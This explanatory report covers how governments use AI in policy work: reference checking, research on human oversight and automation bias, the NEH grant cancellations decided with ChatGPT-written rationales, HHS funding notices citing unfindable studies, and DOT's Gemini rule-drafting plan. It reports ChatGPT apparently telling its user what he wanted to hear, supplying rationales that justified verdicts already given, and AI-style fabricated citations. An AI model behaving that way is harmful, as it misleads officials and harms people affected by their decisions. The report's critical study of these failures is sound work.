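A script can check in a few minutes whether references exist. It looks up each DOI or title in a registry such as Crossref, which holds publishers' records of their articles, and compares the author, title, journal and year. It should flag mismatches as well as missing records, since an invented article can carry another paper's DOI, as Al Kalbani and colleagues found. A person then has to check the flags, many of which will be false alarms because registries lack some small journals and most government reports. None of the 28 submissions would appear in one. It is worth asking the journal's editor before accusing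 a colleague of inventing a source, because the editor's answer is better evidence than a failed search.

There is no comparable register of what sources support. A reviewer has to find the relevant passage, work out what it claims, and judge whether the place, period, population and strength of the finding match the sentence that cites it. In one harmless example, the South African draft states that machine-learning systems can support decisions in healthcare, finance and digital markets, and its footnote cites a paper on predicting share prices in Nepal. The paper has a DOI and a link, so a script would probably accept the citation. Judging by its title, the paper could support the part about finance at most. How much this matters depends on how much of the policy relies on the sentence, which in this case is very little.

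Zyskind's tests showed that language models can do a useful first pass, but someone still has to decide which claims the policy depends on and how close a match must be. Two competent analysts may disagree about that.

### How well people catch a machine's errors

The best-known experiments on officials predate the spread of language models, and their results are mildly reassuring. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 participants and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants decided on the contracts of fictional teachers after receiving a prediction about each teacher, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that contradicted it. Automation bias would have led participants to follow the algorithm more often than the expert, but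 they did not do so in any of the three experiments.

In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, regardless of its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made the civil servants alert to discrimination.

These results apply only in a limited way to reviewing text. They compare trust in a machine with trust in an expert, so they would show no difference for a person who trusts both too much. The task also showed participants the conflicting information. A fabricated citation doesn't conflict with anything on the page, so a reviewer has to look up the source to catch it.

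Closer evidence comes from medicine, where doctors already use language models to draft replies to patients. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 practising doctors a simulated inbox of 18 messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. For each error, 13 to 15 of the doctors missed it, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor addressed all four errors. The sample is small, and the doctors may have been less careful because the inbox had no real patients. But they were experts reading short texts in their own field, which is easier than checking 67 references on someone else's subject.

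People are poor at finding errors in human work too. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of three research papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third. So what looks like deference to a machine may partly be people's general difficulty in finding errors.

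Finding one error should therefore change how a reviewer treats the rest of a document. Suppose a draft misdescribes six sources, and a reviewer who reads all of it has a one-in-three chance of noticing each error, independently of the others. The reviewer will find at least one about 91% of the time, but will find all six in only one draft out of 729. Correcting only the errors found and approving the rest would leave about four in place. Sending the whole draft back for a full check is slower but better, because the errors found suggest there are others.

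### Training, warnings and forced checks

Training alone is a weak remedy. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the group with sound advice. Since every participant had the training, the experiment can't show whether it helped, but the errors still lowered trained doctors' scores. Schroter and colleagues compared trained and untrained reviewers and found that training had only small effects.

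A little training can even make people's answers worse. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave management consultants a business case designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84% of consultants working without AI reached the right answer, against 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. The introduction may have made people trust the tool more without helping them spot its mistakes. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but people may still readily accept plausible wrong answers from newer models.

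Warnings make people more cautious, but not always about the right advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports an experiment in which 400 people answered hard questions, saw a model's advice, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer, and others saw the uncertain parts of the advice highlighted. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. People would probably start ignoring a banner saying "AI-generated, check carefully" even sooner if it appeared on every draft.

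Making people think before they see an AI's answer has worked better. In Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people chose healthier replacements for ingredients in meals. Those who had to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who were immediately shown the answer with an explanation. But participants liked the designs that made them think first least. The equivalent in policy work would be a reviewer summarising a source before reading the draft's description of it.

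The design of a forced check matters because people avoid extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct every error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. A sign-off form would create the same incentive if accepting a reference took one click and rejecting it took much more work.

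Showing sources may also help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports a 308-person experiment in which participants relied less on a model's wrong answers when it provided sources. This supports provenance requirements, provided the sources are real and someone opens them.

### The argument over sign-off

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, is a well-known critic of relying on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the software, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the research suggests they mostly can't.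 Officials struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they often override it when it is right.

Green then argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless. A government can adopt a flawed or controversial tool more easily if it can promise that a human will check the results. When the tool fails, the vendor and the senior officials who chose it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both for public review before adopting the algorithm.

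The South African case fits part of Green's account. The department had no working system for checking references, and the first people to face consequences were two unnamed officials. Whether they deserve those consequences depends on what they knew and what they had been told to check. But Green wrote about algorithms that score and sort people, so the comparison with documents is imperfect. An official can look up whether a cited source exists, but can't look up whether a claimant will commit fraud. Green's doubts about human ability therefore apply less to checking that sources exist than to judging whether the evidence supports a policy.

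The argument for sign-off is that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* by having students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from trusting the aid. The experiment shows that responsibility can change behaviour if people know beforehand what they will answer for, although the students weren't officials and the aid didn't write text.

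Adding more signatories is less promising. *Automation Bias and Errors*, by Skitka and colleagues, reports a related experiment from that year in which two-person crews missed as many failures of the automated aid as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors from following bad instructions, but not errors from failing to notice that the aid had missed something. An unchecked reference list is closer to the second kind of error. Each approver in Pretoria may have taken the earlier approvals as a sign that somebody had checked, and more approvals would only have strengthened that impression.

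Sign-off is easiest to defend when the signature covers a specific task that the signatory has time to do. Looking up 67 references at three minutes each takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes. A named analyst can do that and state that every source exists, and a second analyst can vouch for the claims the recommendation depends on. The minister still answers for the policy but can ask to see both statements before signing. If the department gives the first analyst only ten minutes, the signature proves little and Green's objection applies in full.

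### Testing reviewers with planted errors

One practical way to gather the evidence Green demands would be to plant known errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers find. Airports already do something similar with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test.

Planting errors also becomes more useful as language models improve, because people tend to miss things that are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a briefing isn't the same as searching an image, but a reviewer who has seen fifty clean drafts is likely to read the next one less suspiciously. Planting errors regularly keeps them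 common enough to be worth looking for. It would also help put into practice rules such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which overseers of high-risk systems should remain aware of automation bias.

A department running such a test should plant invented references and misdescribed sources separately, because a script can find most of the former. It should also count false alarms. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which separates the ability to recognise errors from the general readiness to raise an objection. The usual measure is

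d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of errors the reviewer flags, F is the share of sound items the reviewer wrongly flags, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A reviewer who flags 60% of the errors and 10% of the sound items scores about 1.5. One who flags 90% of the errors and 70% of the sound items scores about 0.8. The second reviewer catches more errors but is worse at telling them apart from sound work, and would bury the drafting team in needless queries.

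A department can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors remain in a draft. Harlan Mills proposed this method for software testing in the 1970s. If a department plants ten errors and the reviewers find six, their catch rate is 60%. If they also find three real errors, the draft probably contained about 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5, so about two remain. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier to find, the department will overestimate the reviewers' catch rate and underestimate the number of errors left.

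One test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. Someone who finds six of ten planted sources could have a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so a department would need to pool results across many drafts before comparing training courses or review procedures. It would also need to record every planted source and check that all of them have been removed before clearance, since a forgotten one would leave a fabricated source in a government document. Managers should be careful about punishing misses, because reviewers who fear for their jobs can flag everything, which raises their catch rate without making them better at spotting fabrications.

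## The ChatGPT review of American humanities grants

In the United States, an official used ChatGPT to write reasons for cancelling humanities grants. Those reasons stayed in internal spreadsheets, and the people who lost the grants learned of them only by suing the government. In the Australian and South African cases, outsiders found the false references by reading published documents.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and teaching. In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven scholars and writers sued in federal court in New York. On 7 May 2026 Judge McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that the terminations were unconstitutional and that the officials who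 ordered them had no authority to do so.

Ending a grant is a decision about a particular recipient, so the case falls partly under the older rules for automated decisions. In its SCHUFA ruling, the European Union's highest court had already considered decisions that rely heavily on a machine's score. But ChatGPT wrote a one-sentence explanation for each grant, and officials adopted it as their own reason. Writing the reasons for a government's decision is policy analysis, even when the decision concerns a single museum.

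### From the prompt to the letter

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff began by rating the grants made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. They rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers "high" because it discussed racial discrimination, the taking of Indigenous land and environmental justice, according to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026).

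In March two young men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new cost-cutting body in the president's office, took over the review. The men, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had no experience of government or of awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

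He then turned to the grants that NEH staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt required a factual answer of under 120 characters, with a yes or no followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

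The answers included these:

- A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes counted as DEI. ChatGPT's reason was that it "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials".
- A scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws counted as DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law".
- A series of discussions about Chinese American veterans counted as DEI because it would recognise their experiences and contributions. A programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature did not count, because it "focuses on veterans".

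The prompt explains much of the result, although ChatGPT may also have inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to satisfy him, as McMahon suspected. The words "at all" meant that even a slight connection to diversity counted, and almost any project about people or culture has one. The prompt also asked for the verdict before the explanation. Unless the version Fox used worked through the question before answering, it could only justify a verdict it had already given.

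Fox copied the answers word for word into spreadsheets with a column headed "DEI Rationale", then combined them with the staff ratings to make lists of grants to cancel. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that ended because the review had marked them as DEI. She found that DOGE ended the others, which had no such label, because they dated from the Biden administration. Only about 40 grants from those years survived, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

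The termination letters mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. One version, dated 1 April, said the award no longer served the agency's priorities and "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had not examined whether individual grantees had complied. The letter also cited an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy. Grantees who wanted to object could respond only to these general grounds, and had no way of knowing that a spreadsheet listed a specific reason for cancelling their grant.

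### Who signed and who decided

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, let DOGE staff send the letters under his name but had no other part in them. DOGE staff drafted the letters, typed his signature and sent them from an email address outside NEH's official channels.

Nobody had told McDonald that ChatGPT wrote the rationales, but he noticed that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he emailed Fox that funding should continue wherever the rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. The day before McDonald's email, Fox had written to him about "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

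The government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he had. McMahon gave more weight to the emails. She noted that McDonald could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others, and she called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". In her earlier preliminary ruling, *NEH Order 7 25 2025* (2025), she had pointed out that the grant terms allowed only NEH's Office of Grant Management to revise awards.

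In South Africa, people approved a text without checking its references, whereas McDonald saw problems but had no power to act on them. Naming an official on each letter would have satisfied a rule that required only that, but it would not have identified the two people who had chosen the grants. An auditor would need a record of who made the list, who objected and who overruled the objection.

### Whether the reasons were ChatGPT's or the government's

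McMahon writes that the government attributed any viewpoint discrimination to ChatGPT. In the parts of the brief she quotes, the government makes a milder claim, that Fox used the tool to bring out context and to "inform DEI rationale". Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". On this view, the answers were like notes prepared by an assistant, and a court should judge the official's decision rather than the notes.

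McMahon rejected the argument. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the test, and had then adopted the answers without meaningful review. Neither Fox nor the government could identify a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. She observed that lawyers caught with invented citations could offer the same excuse, and that most accept their punishment. She held that AI-generated classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" when the government adopts them in its official actions.

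Fox's testimony further weakened the argument. One cancelled grant was for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. ChatGPT had classified the grant as DEI because the massacre "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox agreed with that classification under oath, and when a lawyer asked why, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

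It matters whether the government is responsible because it wrote the prompt or because it adopted the answers. Fox wrote the test about DEI himself, so the prompt was strong evidence that the government was selecting by viewpoint. But the prompt did not mention race, religion or sex. ChatGPT introduced those in hundreds of rationales, which became the government's reasons because Fox adopted them. He also admitted that he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race.

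A harder case would involve an official who reads every answer carefully, rejects many and overlooks a few discriminatory ones. McMahon's wording seems broad enough to treat those answers as the government's own too, but she didn't have to decide such a case. A good argument for that result is that an agency could otherwise avoid responsibility for its reasons by having software write them. It would be harder, though, to prove that the official had intended to discriminate.

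### The grounds of the ruling

The first ground was free speech. McMahon found that the government had ended grants because it associated them with a viewpoint it disliked or with the previous administration. The government had argued that it did not have to fund every kind of speech. She accepted that Congress can limit what a programme funds and that a new administration can set lawful priorities for future grants. But Congress had set no such limit for NEH, and had told it to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities.

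McMahon also found a violation of equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by government. The government denied that it had classified grants by protected characteristics, and argued that it needed only a rational basis for the terminations, such as cutting waste. She held that the terminations would fail even that lenient test, because the race or sex of the people a project studies does not indicate its merit or cost.

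The remaining ground was that DOGE lacked authority. Congress had given the power to make grants to NEH's chair, and no law gave DOGE any power over them.

None of these grounds depends on the use of AI. DOGE would still have lacked authority if its staff had carefully read every application, and reasons based on race would have been just as unlawful if a person had written them. McMahon treated the ratings by NEH's own staff as part of the same unconstitutional process. The ruling therefore doesn't prohibit agencies from using language models to review grants.

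McMahon also did not rule on whether an explanation of under 120 characters, written by a model that had seen only a short summary, could satisfy the American duty of reasoned decision-making. For policy analysis in general, this is the most important question the case left open. The duty comes mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act and requires agencies to act on evidence and explain their actions reasonably. The plaintiffs had brought claims under the Act, but McMahon did not decide them because they would have added nothing to the remedy and recent Supreme Court orders had put her power to hear them in doubt.

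### How the prompts came to light

When McMahon granted a preliminary injunction in July 2025, she did not know that ChatGPT had been used to review the grants. The government then produced 27 documents as the administrative record, the materials before the agency when it acted. The documents did not show how the grants were selected.

In October the plaintiffs asked for discovery to continue during the government shutdown, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence and answer questions under oath. In December McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete, ordered the government to add to it and permitted discovery to find the missing material. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT for the first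 time. The evidence included a spreadsheet of grant descriptions and ChatGPT's answers. The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald in depositions, which are pretrial interviews under oath.

On 6 March 2026, the plaintiffs relied on this evidence when they asked for judgment without a trial, as the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) describes. Later that month, the court allowed them to put videos of the depositions back online, according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

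The prompt was valuable as evidence of motive because anyone who delegates sorting to a language model has to put some version of the test into words, which officials who sort files by hand may never do. McMahon read Fox's question as an ideological filter whose only purpose was to find disfavoured viewpoints. The wording alone hardly proves that, since one of the president's orders had also required agencies to identify grantees funded for DEI work, and an official could have used the same prompt to draw up that list. Fox's testimony that he was looking for additional grants to terminate is stronger evidence.

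### If the prompts had been lost

The plaintiffs would probably still have won without the ChatGPT files, but on thinner evidence for some claims than for others.

| Claim | Other evidence | What the ChatGPT files added |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Staff ratings, a public post by DOGE, and the government's admission that it ended grants over their perceived link to DEI | The exact test and a reason for each grant |
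| Equal protection | Fox's list of search words and his testimony | Hundreds of reasons that referred to race, religion or sex |
| Lack of authority | Emails and testimony about who chose the grants and sent the letters | Further evidence that DOGE made its own selection |

The July 2025 ruling supports this. Even without the files, McMahon thought the free speech claim was likely to succeed. She did not yet think so of the claim about DOGE's authority, and it was mainly the emails and depositions that changed the outcome there. Losing the files would have weakened the equal protection claim most. The search words would still have been damaging, but Fox gave some of his most revealing answers when lawyers asked him about particular rationales. Without the text of those rationales, the lawyers could have asked only general questions, and he could have answered that he did not remember.

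Some evidence in the case was lost because Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used the messaging app Signal and messages were deleted automatically. The scholarly associations asked McMahon to penalise the government for this. She refused because the associations had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of court.

The same rules would apply to a lost chat history. A federal court may presume that missing electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. Carelessness isn't enough, although the court can order milder measures if the loss harmed the other side's case. An agency that let its prompts expire through neglect could therefore end up better off than one that kept them. This is a strong argument for keeping prompts as public records before anyone sues.

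The plaintiffs also had the right to sue, because they or their members had lost specific grants. McMahon had dismissed their wider claims about closed programmes and staff cuts, partly because they had not shown the concrete injury that federal courts require. People who object to AI-written reasons for a general policy may face the same obstacle, in which case no court will order the government to disclose the prompt to them.

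### The appeals

The plaintiffs appealed against the dismissal of those wider claims on 1 August 2025. The appeal concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes, not the use of ChatGPT, and was still under way when they announced their victory in ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding*.

A higher court could also overturn the May ruling without considering who was responsible for ChatGPT's reasons. The government first argued that ending a grant is a contract dispute and belongs in a specialised court for money claims. McMahon answered that the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution, not on their grant agreements, and that her order did not require immediate payment.

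The wider dispute over terminated grants continues. Guillén (2026) reports in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants* that an appeals court ruled in August against a mass freeze of grants by the Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies, but held that the agencies can't be forced to pay the grants out. McMahon's order has a similar limit. It cancels the termination notices, but grantees may have to bring a separate claim for money they are still owed.

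## Citations that could not be found in American teen pregnancy policy

McMahon did not decide whether ChatGPT's one-line explanations met the American duty of reasoned decision-making. On 19 August 2026, three months after her ruling, another federal judge, Christopher Cooper, applied that duty to official documents that cited studies nobody could find. His decision in *Hennepin County v. Department of Health and Human Services* temporarily blocked new rules for teen pregnancy prevention grants. The citations were one of several problems he identified, and his ruling did not depend on who or what had written them.

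### The notices and their seven articles

Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010 and set aside $101 million for it in 2026. After administrative costs, three-quarters of the money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. The rest pays for developing and testing new ones.

On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services published a funding notice for each type of grant. Applicants now had to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which the notices defined as understanding how the body works "in a state of health". Three days later the department cancelled nearly all the existing grants, which had been due to run until 2028.

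The notices claimed that girls who learn body literacy "are much more likely to remain abstinent compared to their body-illiterate peers". They cited seven journal articles, several of them for this claim. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education organisation sued on 14 July. In a sworn declaration for the plaintiffs, Kate Talmor reported that five of the seven articles could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be invented. The other three were not in the journals named, but had titles similar to those of articles in other journals.

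Hennepin County's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion* (2026) adds that the three similar articles were by the authors the department had listed, and argues that they would not have helped the department anyway. One examined sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but the department had cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex. Another reviewed how well fertility-awareness methods work for family planning, and did not support the claim about abstinence. Correcting the titles and journal names would therefore have made these references harder to catch, because a script that looks up references would have accepted them.

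If Talmor is right that only two of the seven articles can be found as cited, even a very light check would have exposed the problem. Someone who looked up two at random would have had about a 5% chance (2/7 × 1/6) of finding both as cited, and anyone who looked up three was certain to find a bad citation. It is hard to believe that anyone at the department made such a check before publication.

Other claims in the notices had no citation. Grantees were supposed to teach young men how "repeated or artificially stimulated arousal may affect neural development and behavior over time". Hennepin County points out that the department offered no evidence for this or the other new curriculum requirements. A reviewer who checked only the footnotes would have missed these claims.

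### What the judge did with the citations

Cooper gave his reasons in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's 61-page *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). He addressed the citations in one sentence, writing that the studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He then referred to the notices and quoted Talmor's count.

The plaintiffs had asked the judge to infer that the department had probably used AI to draft the notices, but he did not make that finding. His phrase describes a type of error, and he used the word "appear" where the plaintiffs had called two articles "simply made up".

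Techdirt's headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), goes further than the ruling. Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) blocks the grant policy and doesn't mention AI.

AI is still a plausible explanation, since language models often attach real authors to titles that are slightly or entirely wrong. A person working from poor notes can also put an article in the wrong journal, but that kind of mistake is less likely to explain the two apparently invented articles. Drafts, prompts and tool logs could settle the question, but Cooper did not yet have the full administrative record.

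He found the policy likely to be "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for government action that is unreasonable or not reasonably explained. Most of his reasons had nothing to do with the citations:

- The notices required grantees to avoid "gender ideology" and content that "normalizes" teenage sex, but did not define either term.
- The department required abstinence teaching from every grantee without addressing evidence that teaching only abstinence does not work. Congress had also set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence programmes.
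- The department did not acknowledge or explain major changes, such as cutting most projects from five years to two and giving bonus points to applicants that had never held a grant.

The citations mattered only to the body literacy requirement, and even there Cooper had other grounds. The department itself had written of a "near absence" of standards for teaching the subject. According to evidence the department did not contest, no existing pregnancy prevention curriculum both centred on body literacy and met the other new conditions, so grantees had no proven programme to repeat.

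Cooper would almost certainly have blocked the policy even if all seven citations had been accurate. The ruling is therefore weak authority for saying that a fabricated citation makes a policy unlawful. When a citation is false, a court has to ask what other support the claim has and how much the decision depends on the claim. American judges must also consider whether an agency's error did any harm. An invented footnote may have no legal effect if it supports an uncontroversial sentence, but it could be decisive if it provides the only evidence for a costly requirement.

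The statute required proof of effectiveness for most of the money, so the department could not present body literacy simply as a matter of values. An agency without such a requirement could delete its bad footnotes and defend its choice as a policy preference, although it would still have to give a reasonable explanation.

### Why the government's lawyers could not repair the notices

HHS barely defended its evidence in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Its lawyers wrote that a full discussion of the merits was impossible in an emergency, but predicted that a complete review would show that the department had "considered the available evidence". They pointed to pages 5 to 12 as an example of how well the notices explained the new priorities. Those pages include the disputed citations, but the lawyers did not mention the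 citations when they argued that the policy was reasonable.

At the hearing, the government's lawyer tried to soften the policy by saying that not all teaching had to address abstinence or body literacy, and that grantees could discuss teenage sex in an age-appropriate way. Cooper replied that these qualifications might be sensible, "But they were proposed by counsel, not the agency." They differed from what the notices said, and he could judge only the reasons the department had given when it acted.

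This rule exists because Congress gave the decision to the department, not its lawyers. If a lawyer could supply the reasons later, an agency could decide first and look for a justification only if somebody sued. Applicants, who had only the notices to go by, also could not have known which rules applied to them.

Cooper used the rule against the lawyer's qualifications because nobody had tried to defend the citations. The same rule would apply if a lawyer brought seven better studies to the hearing. Deloitte's Australian client could accept a new source for six footnotes, but a court reviewing an American agency's decision has to ask whether officials relied on that source when they made the decision.

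The department may still have a partial answer if the full record shows that officials had read real studies on body literacy before June. The errors in the notices would then look more like bad referencing than missing evidence. Cooper warned that conclusions reached so quickly, without that record, might change. If the record does not show that officials had read such studies, the department has to reconsider the policy and issue new notices with reasons it can support.

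Officials would have to look at the evidence before adopting the same policy again, though this may still achieve little, since they could readopt it with better footnotes. Two of the nearest real articles contained nothing about whether the teaching works. The department would then have to drop the claim about abstinence, find other evidence for it, or admit that the idea is untested. Admitting that might justify an experimental grant, though Cooper also faulted the department for requiring every experiment to focus on body literacy.

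### What the order changed

The order stops the department from carrying out the new policy while the case continues, but does not restore the cancelled grants. As in the humanities case, the government argued that disputes over terminated grants belong in the specialised court for contract claims. Cooper thought the plaintiffs might well win that argument eventually, but considered the law too unsettled to order payments that the government might never recover. One plaintiff, the sex-education organisation, had no grant agreement and so had a stronger case for staying in his court. But he found that its expected losses, mainly membership fees, were not serious enough to justify emergency relief.

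The headline of HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) is therefore misleading. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, which runs programmes in Iowa and Nebraska, had already begun laying off staff. King County, in Washington state, expected the money for its study of a programme for young men to run out within two months, which would largely waste three years of work. The order gives such groups a chance to compete for new money under different rules. The department had planned to fund its new grants with money from the cancelled projects, and the order stops it from awarding that money under the blocked notices.

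The department did not respond to *The Washington Post*'s request for comment, HealthDay reports. Cooper told both sides to propose a schedule for the rest of the case by 1 September.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

The same department had faced a similar embarrassment a year earlier. In May 2025 the White House published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report, an assessment of children's health led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Reporters soon found that several studies it cited did not exist. According to HealthDay, *The Washington Post* found at least 21 dead links among the 522 footnotes in the first version.

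The missing studies are much stronger evidence of fabrication than the dead links. The *Post* also found that some web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations. This is more direct evidence of AI use than any that Cooper had, but it shows only that someone used the software to find or format sources, not who wrote the surrounding text.

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues". The department said it had corrected minor citation and formatting errors and that the substance of the report was unchanged. The White House posted a revised version that replaced the invented studies with real sources.

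"Formatting" is a poor description of citing a study that does not exist, because the claim is left with no source rather than one that is hard to find. Replacing the study while keeping the conclusion raises the same doubt as Deloitte's replacement footnotes. Some of the report's claims may well be true and well supported by research. The defence that the substance was unchanged would be more convincing if the department had published, for each replaced source, the claim it was cited for and the passage in the new source that supports that claim.

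No court ordered the department to do this, and probably none could have. Judges can review an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act only if it is final and has legal consequences. The department argued that its funding notices did not qualify because they merely invited applications. Cooper disagreed, since the notices set binding conditions and excluded applicants who did not meet them. The MAHA report, by contrast, assessed a problem and imposed no conditions. Many evidence reviews and options papers also impose none, so a court may never consider a fabricated source in one of them unless an agency later relies on the document for a binding decision.

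### What a disclosure rule would add

Cooper could reject the department's reasons without seeing a prompt or learning which tool, if any, had produced the citations. In the humanities case, the plaintiffs had to litigate for months to get the ChatGPT files. In this case, the faults were visible in public documents, and the plaintiffs' lawyers filed their evidence 22 days after the notices appeared. Requiring sources that outsiders can check gives them some protection even when an agency keeps no record of how it wrote a document or refuses to release it.

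A rule requiring agencies to disclose their use of AI would help mainly before publication, by giving reviewers a reason to look up the references. After someone finds an error, the department could also use the disclosures to identify other documents to check. If it had kept the prompts and outputs as well, investigators could find out whether AI had chosen the evidence or only tidied the reference list, which affects how much of the analysis needs redoing.

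If the notices had disclosed that AI helped draft them, five of the seven articles would still have been impossible to find as cited, and the claim about neural development would still have had no source. Disclosure might even make readers less careful with documents that carry no AI label, including those written with undisclosed AI help.

A requirement to link each factual claim to a specific passage, and to name the official who had read it, would have addressed the problem more directly. Looking up seven articles at three minutes each takes about 20 minutes, and reading the ones that exist might take a day. An official who did that would have learned before publication that the claim about abstinence needed other evidence or had to be removed.

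## AI-drafted regulations at the US Department of Transportation

The Department of Transportation (DOT) told its staff that it wanted a language model to do most of the work of writing regulations, whereas the health department never disclosed whether AI had helped to write its teen pregnancy notices. DOT rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals, so a badly reasoned rule could lead to injuries as well as lawsuits.

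### The Gemini plan

ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six staff members. In December 2025, more than 100 employees had watched a demonstration of the department's version of Google's Gemini. One of them recalled the presenter claiming that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, leaving the rest to staff. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords. Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule for public comment, but one staff member noticed that the text of the rule seemed to be missing.

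At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a goal of 30 days from the first idea to a draft ready for White House review. He told colleagues that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to the meeting notes, he said the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, only one that was "good enough."

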